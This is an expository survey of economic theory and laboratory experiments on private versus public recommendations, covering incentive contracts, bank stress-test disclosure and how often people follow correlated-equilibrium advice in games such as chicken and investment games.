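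Suppose there are two workers and working costs each of them 1. A worker who works always completes her task, and one who shirks completes it half the time. The project succeeds only if both tasks are complete. If the other works, working raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1, so a bonus of 2 covers the cost. If the other shirks, it raises the chance only from 1/4 to 1/2, so the bonus must be 4. (Each bonus needs to be very slightly higher to break ties.)

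If the firm offered both workers 2, there would still be an equilibrium in which both shirk. With public contracts, the firm has to offer 4 to one worker, so that she works whatever the other does, and 2 to the other. The total is 6, and two identical workers get unequal pay.

The firm does better by hiding who comes first. If each worker thinks she is equally likely to be first or second, working raises the chance of success by 3/8 on average, and a bonus of 2.67 is enough. The total falls to 5.33. To create this uncertainty, the firm draws a starting number from a long list and gives it to one worker and the next number to the other. Only the lowest possible number comes with a bonus of 4 and the highest with a bonus of 2, so nearly everybody gets 2.67.

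Under private contracts, Halac and colleagues find that paying identical workers differently is strictly worse for the firm. If the workers differ, uncertainty about rank still helps the firm if their costs are similar enough. In this example, the firm should rank them openly only if one worker's cost is at least four times the other's.

The gain disappears if one worker's effort makes another's less useful. Each worker then has the least incentive to work when everybody else works, so the firm has to pay each of them enough to work in that case, whatever their rank.

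The firm's gain from private contracts can also disappear if workers talk. Halac and colleagues show that when workers can prove to each other what they were offered, there is an equilibrium in which they all do so and the firm does no better than with public contracts. They suggest this may help explain why firms forbid employees to discuss pay. Morris and colleagues similarly find that a principal who fears the worst pattern of information sharing, as well as the worst equilibrium, can do no better than with a public signal.

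### The case for public disclosure

Inostroza and Pavan study a principal that can only speak publicly, such as a regulator that publishes the results of a bank's stress test. Many investors, each with some private information about the bank, decide whether to fund it. A bank of strength θ survives if the share of investors who fund it is above 1 − θ, so a bank of strength 0.4 needs more than 60 percent of them.

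This private information can replace private messages. If Ana's green and amber messages came from her own research, the principal could say nothing and both agents would invest. If it published the state instead, it could guarantee joint investment only in the good state, which has probability 0.3.

Inostroza and Pavan prove that the best public policy leads all investors to take the same action. After the announcement, each investor can predict what the others will do but not why. An investor who expects the others to invest can't tell whether they think the bank will survive anyway or are relying on each other to invest. Inostroza and Pavan therefore recommend stress tests that make the market's reaction predictable without making investors agree on how sound the bank is.

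A pass or fail result is enough if announcements never change which investors are more optimistic than others. If announcements can change this, publishing more detail may help. The best test may also pass some banks while failing stronger ones, because this makes it harder for investors to agree on a bank's strength.

Inostroza and Pavan acknowledge that telling different investors different things can help where it is feasible, so none of this proves that public disclosure is better than private messages. Their result matters most to a principal that can't speak privately or expects its messages to leak.

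Public information can also be more powerful when agents can change their actions as events unfold, as in *Informational Puts* (2024). The principal holds back an inconclusive public signal and releases it if agents start to abandon the action it wants. This policy guarantees the principal whatever it could have achieved by choosing the equilibrium. In games where agents act only once, the principal usually cannot guarantee that much, even with private messages.

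### How much reasoning the guarantee requires

Under the best public signal, investing is worthwhile whatever the other agent does, so neither agent needs to predict the other's choice. The private schemes require agents to reason about each other's reasoning. In the scheme with green and amber, Ben has to realise that Ana will invest when she sees green. When Ana sees amber, she has to realise that Ben has realised this. In the coin scheme, an agent with the number 10 needs ten steps of this kind of reasoning.

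Suppose agents can follow only a limited number of steps and stay out if they need more. The table shows how often both invest.

| Steps agents can follow | Best public signal | Green and amber | Coin scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |

Agents also need confidence in each other at every step. Ben gains only 0.04 if Ana invests on green and stays out on amber. If he thinks there is more than about a 5 percent chance that she will stay out even on green, he may stay out too. In the coin scheme, an agent can tolerate about a 14 percent chance that an agent with a lower number will fail to invest. The coin scheme needs longer chains of reasoning but allows more doubt at each step, so which scheme is safer depends on how people reason.

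## Whether people follow private recommendations in experiments

The theory assumes that agents know the policy, update their beliefs correctly and expect other agents to obey. Experimenters usually announce the policy and quiz participants on it, so laboratory studies mainly test the other two assumptions. When obedience is in their interest, participants follow between about half and nine-tenths of recommendations. Some refuse because they misjudge the state, some because they doubt that others will obey, and some because they dislike being treated worse than another participant.

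### Partners who always obey

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tried to get people to follow private recommendations in a game of chicken. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, report the game's payoffs. If both drivers swerved, each got 39. If only one swerved, that driver got 9 and the other got 48. If neither swerved, each got 3. The policy recommended swerving to both drivers with probability 0.25, to only the first with probability 0.375, and to only the second with probability 0.375. If both obeyed, each would get 31.1 on average, compared with 28.5 from a public coin toss between the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves.

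Participants followed about 80 percent of the recommendations when they played against other people. When they played against a computer program that always obeyed, they followed recommendations closely enough to produce the intended equilibrium. People may care less about a program's payoff than about a person's, so Cason and Sharma added a treatment in which another participant received the program's earnings. Obedience remained high. They conclude that participants refused recommendations because of doubt about the other player rather than concern about payoffs.

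The policy left no room for such doubt. As in the mismatching game with the same probabilities, a player who hears "swerve" believes with probability 0.6 that the other has heard "drive on". If the other obeys, both actions have an expected payoff of 21. If the other ignores each recommendation a tenth of the time, swerving is worth 21.6 and driving on 21.9, so the player should disobey. (Duffy and Feltovich put the payoff in the game's mixed equilibrium at 20.4, but the payoffs they print give 21, so one of these figures may be slightly off.)

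### Good and bad recommendations

Duffy and Feltovich had 192 participants play another version of chicken with changing partners, for 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. Each player got 7 if both swerved and 0 if neither did. If only one swerved, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Each participant faced one of four policies. The instructions gave the policy's probabilities and explained that following the recommendations was optional.

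| Policy | Both told to swerve | One told to swerve | Neither told to swerve | Payoff if all obey | Followed | Followed by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| Coin toss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| Bad | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
| Not an equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

The last column shows how often players would match the recommendations if they ignored the advice and played the mixed equilibrium. The policy in the bottom row would give the highest payoffs if everyone followed it, but a player who hears "swerve" gains about 1.4 by driving on. Participants learned to ignore it, so they were not just trying to please the experimenter.

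The bad policy satisfies obedience, yet people followed it only slightly more often than chance. The observed compliance rates help explain why, because they determine how much a player gains by obeying.

| Recommendation | Gain from obeying if the other always obeys | Gain at observed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Good policy, "drive on" | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Good policy, "swerve" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad policy, "drive on" | 0.3 | About 0 |
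| Bad policy, "swerve" | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Other participants' refusals removed most of the reason to follow recommendations under the bad policy, but following was still profitable under the good one. Duffy and Feltovich did not ask participants what they expected others to do, so this is only indirect evidence that they doubted others would follow. Participants were also more likely to follow if doing so had been profitable before, although past success explained little of their behaviour.

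Even the good policy brought the players little. Their average payoff was 5.44, compared with 5.39 without recommendations and 6.33 under full obedience.

### Recommendations that favour one player

*Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) studies refusals to follow recommendations in a game where doubt about what others will do matters less. Two players both get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, one gets a larger amount M and the other a smaller amount n. A fair random draw decides which player the recommendations favour, and each player can infer the other's recommendation from their own.

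Participants nearly always followed a recommendation that favoured them. They refused unfavourable ones more often when the gap between M and n was larger, or when n was smaller and they gave up less by refusing. Some apparently preferred nothing for both players to a small payoff for themselves and a large one for the other. In the researchers' model, a player who cares about the inequality of final payoffs refuses if being one point behind the other player bothers them more than losing n ÷ (M − n) points. This threshold is 2.33 when the payoffs are 10 and 7, but only 0.08 when they are 13 and 1. A lottery policy shuffles the roles, which gives everyone the same chances beforehand but doesn't remove this reason to refuse.

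In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) compared two policies for the game of chicken in an experiment with 96 participants. Under the first, a coin toss decided which player was told to swerve, so each player could infer the other's message from their own. The second was Aumann's private scheme, which Duffy and Feltovich had used as their good policy. Both policies gave each player an average payoff of 14 if everyone obeyed.

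| Recommendation | Coin toss: followed | Coin toss: loss from disobeying | Private: followed | Private: loss from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Swerve" | 88% | 9 | 75% | 3 |
| "Drive on" | 69% | 3 | 65% | 3 |

The loss from disobeying is calculated assuming that the other player obeys. Compliance differed significantly between the policies only for "swerve", where this loss was three times as large under the coin toss. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that secrecy itself lowers compliance. Bone and colleagues suggest that some players who heard "drive on" swerved hoping to reach the equal outcome of 14 each, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

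### Recommended routes

In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, Zhu and Savla (2022) had 33 students choose among three roads 100 times each. The students received recommendations from an obedient policy and followed them about 87 percent of the time. This is the highest compliance with recommended routes, but the experiment provides little evidence about obedience.

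But Zhu and Savla had told participants to follow the recommendations in proportion to a rating displayed on the screen, which summarised earlier reviews of them. They also paid participants more for choosing similarly to earlier participants, not for reaching their destination quickly. A computer simulated the other drivers and displayed forecast travel times, so participants hardly needed to predict what others would do. The study can't separate the effects of incorrect updating, doubt about others and dislike of unequal payoffs.

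### Public and private persuasion compared

In *Persuading an audience*, Ziegler (2023) tested public and private recommendations with a hidden state. He had 432 participants play Bergemann and Morris's investment game in pairs for 60 rounds. Investments were complements for some participants and substitutes for others. Some received public recommendations and others private ones. A computer made the recommendations, and participants knew the policy it followed.

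Each participant faced three policies. All of them recommended investment to both players in the good state but differed in how often they recommended it in the bad state. A player who stayed out always earned 170 points. If everybody obeyed, following a recommendation to invest gained a player at least 22 points under the *cautious* policy and less than 5 under the *tight* one, but lost the player more than 5 under the *excessive* one. Ziegler calls these policies low, optimal and high.

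Participants followed 78 to 90 percent of the recommendations that theory predicts they would follow. Under the cautious and tight policies, they followed public recommendations about 5 percentage points more often than private ones, although the incentives to obey were nearly equal.

| Game | Predicted effect of public instead of private messages on investment | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | +3 points | +9 points |
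| Substitutes | −4 points | −1 point, not significant |

The theoretical advantage of secrecy with substitutes therefore disappeared. Ziegler's evidence on the possible reasons is unusually detailed:

- *Wrong updating.* After a recommendation to invest, participants thought the good state somewhat less likely than Bayes' rule implies. The error was similar for public and private messages, so it explains some refusals but not the gap between the two.
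- *Doubt about others.* Participants expected less compliance with private recommendations, and they were right. They also made more mistakes in quizzes about private policies, and their behaviour under these policies was more erratic.
- *Unequal treatment.* Some participants heard "invest" in a bad state in the first round of a private policy, while their partner heard "don't invest". They invested about 12 percentage points less often in later rounds. Bad advice had almost no such effect under public policies, where both players received it.

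Ziegler estimates that about 61 percent of the unpredicted advantage of public messages over private ones comes from the complexity of private messages, and the rest from the reaction to bad advice. He did not plan this part of the analysis in advance. A standard measure of how much participants dislike unequal payoffs did not explain the advantage, so they may have objected to the unequal advice itself.

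### Why a tight policy loses compliance

Ziegler's game with complements and private messages shows how much players must trust a policy for it to work. Let p be the probability that, in the bad state, a given player hears "invest" while the other hears "don't invest". Let f be the probability that a player who hears "invest" obeys, and suppose that players who hear "don't invest" always obey.

In the good state, investing gains a player 40 points if the other also invests and 10 points otherwise. In the bad state, a player who invests alone loses 100. The two states are equally likely, so obeying is worthwhile if

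10 + 30f ≥ 100p.

| Policy | p | Investment rate if all obey | Compliance by the other player needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience holds with equality | 0.40 | 70% | 100% |
| Tight | 0.34 | 67% | 80% |
| Cautious | 0.14 | 57% | 13% |
| No trust needed | 0.10 | 55% | 0% |

In the first row, a player who sees any chance that the other will refuse should also refuse. The other can reason the same way, so a small doubt can end all investment. The principal can prevent this by leaving *slack* in the obedience condition, recommending investment less often in the bad state so that obeying brings a clear gain. The cautious policy lowers investment by 10 percentage points compared with the tight one, but a player should follow it even if the other is likely to refuse.

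Ziegler's estimates imply that participants in this setting expected about 60 percent compliance under the tight policy, below the 80 percent needed, and 72 percent under the cautious one, far above the 13 percent needed.

Slack also protects against errors in updating. Even if the other player always obeys, investing is worthwhile only if the good state has probability at least 71.4 percent. The correct belief that the state is good after hearing "invest" is 74.6 percent under the tight policy and 87.7 percent under the cautious one. Participants' average beliefs were too low under both policies, at about 70 and 80 percent, but fell below the threshold only under the tight one.

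Slack also helps with risk aversion. Ziegler offered participants lotteries with odds and payoffs similar to the game's but with no other player. Both lotteries paid more on average than the safe option, but about 86 percent of participants accepted the one that matched the cautious policy, and only about 45 percent accepted the one that matched the tight policy.

Across all the treatments, the tight policies should have produced about 10 percentage points more investment than the cautious ones, but they produced about 2.5 points less. In the private version with complements, the cautious policy produces more investment whenever compliance with "invest" under the tight policy is less than 57/67, or about 85 percent, of compliance under the cautious one.

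The need for slack depends on how agents affect each other. In the game with substitutes, a player who doubts that the other will obey is more willing to invest. Slack is still useful there because players may misjudge the state or dislike risk.

In a second experiment with 360 participants, Ziegler let 120 of them act as principals, who earned more when others invested. The principals chose public messages 55 percent of the time, and more often when investments were complements. They tended to recommend investment too often and underestimated how much this reduced compliance. With experience, they chose cautious policies more often relative to tight ones.
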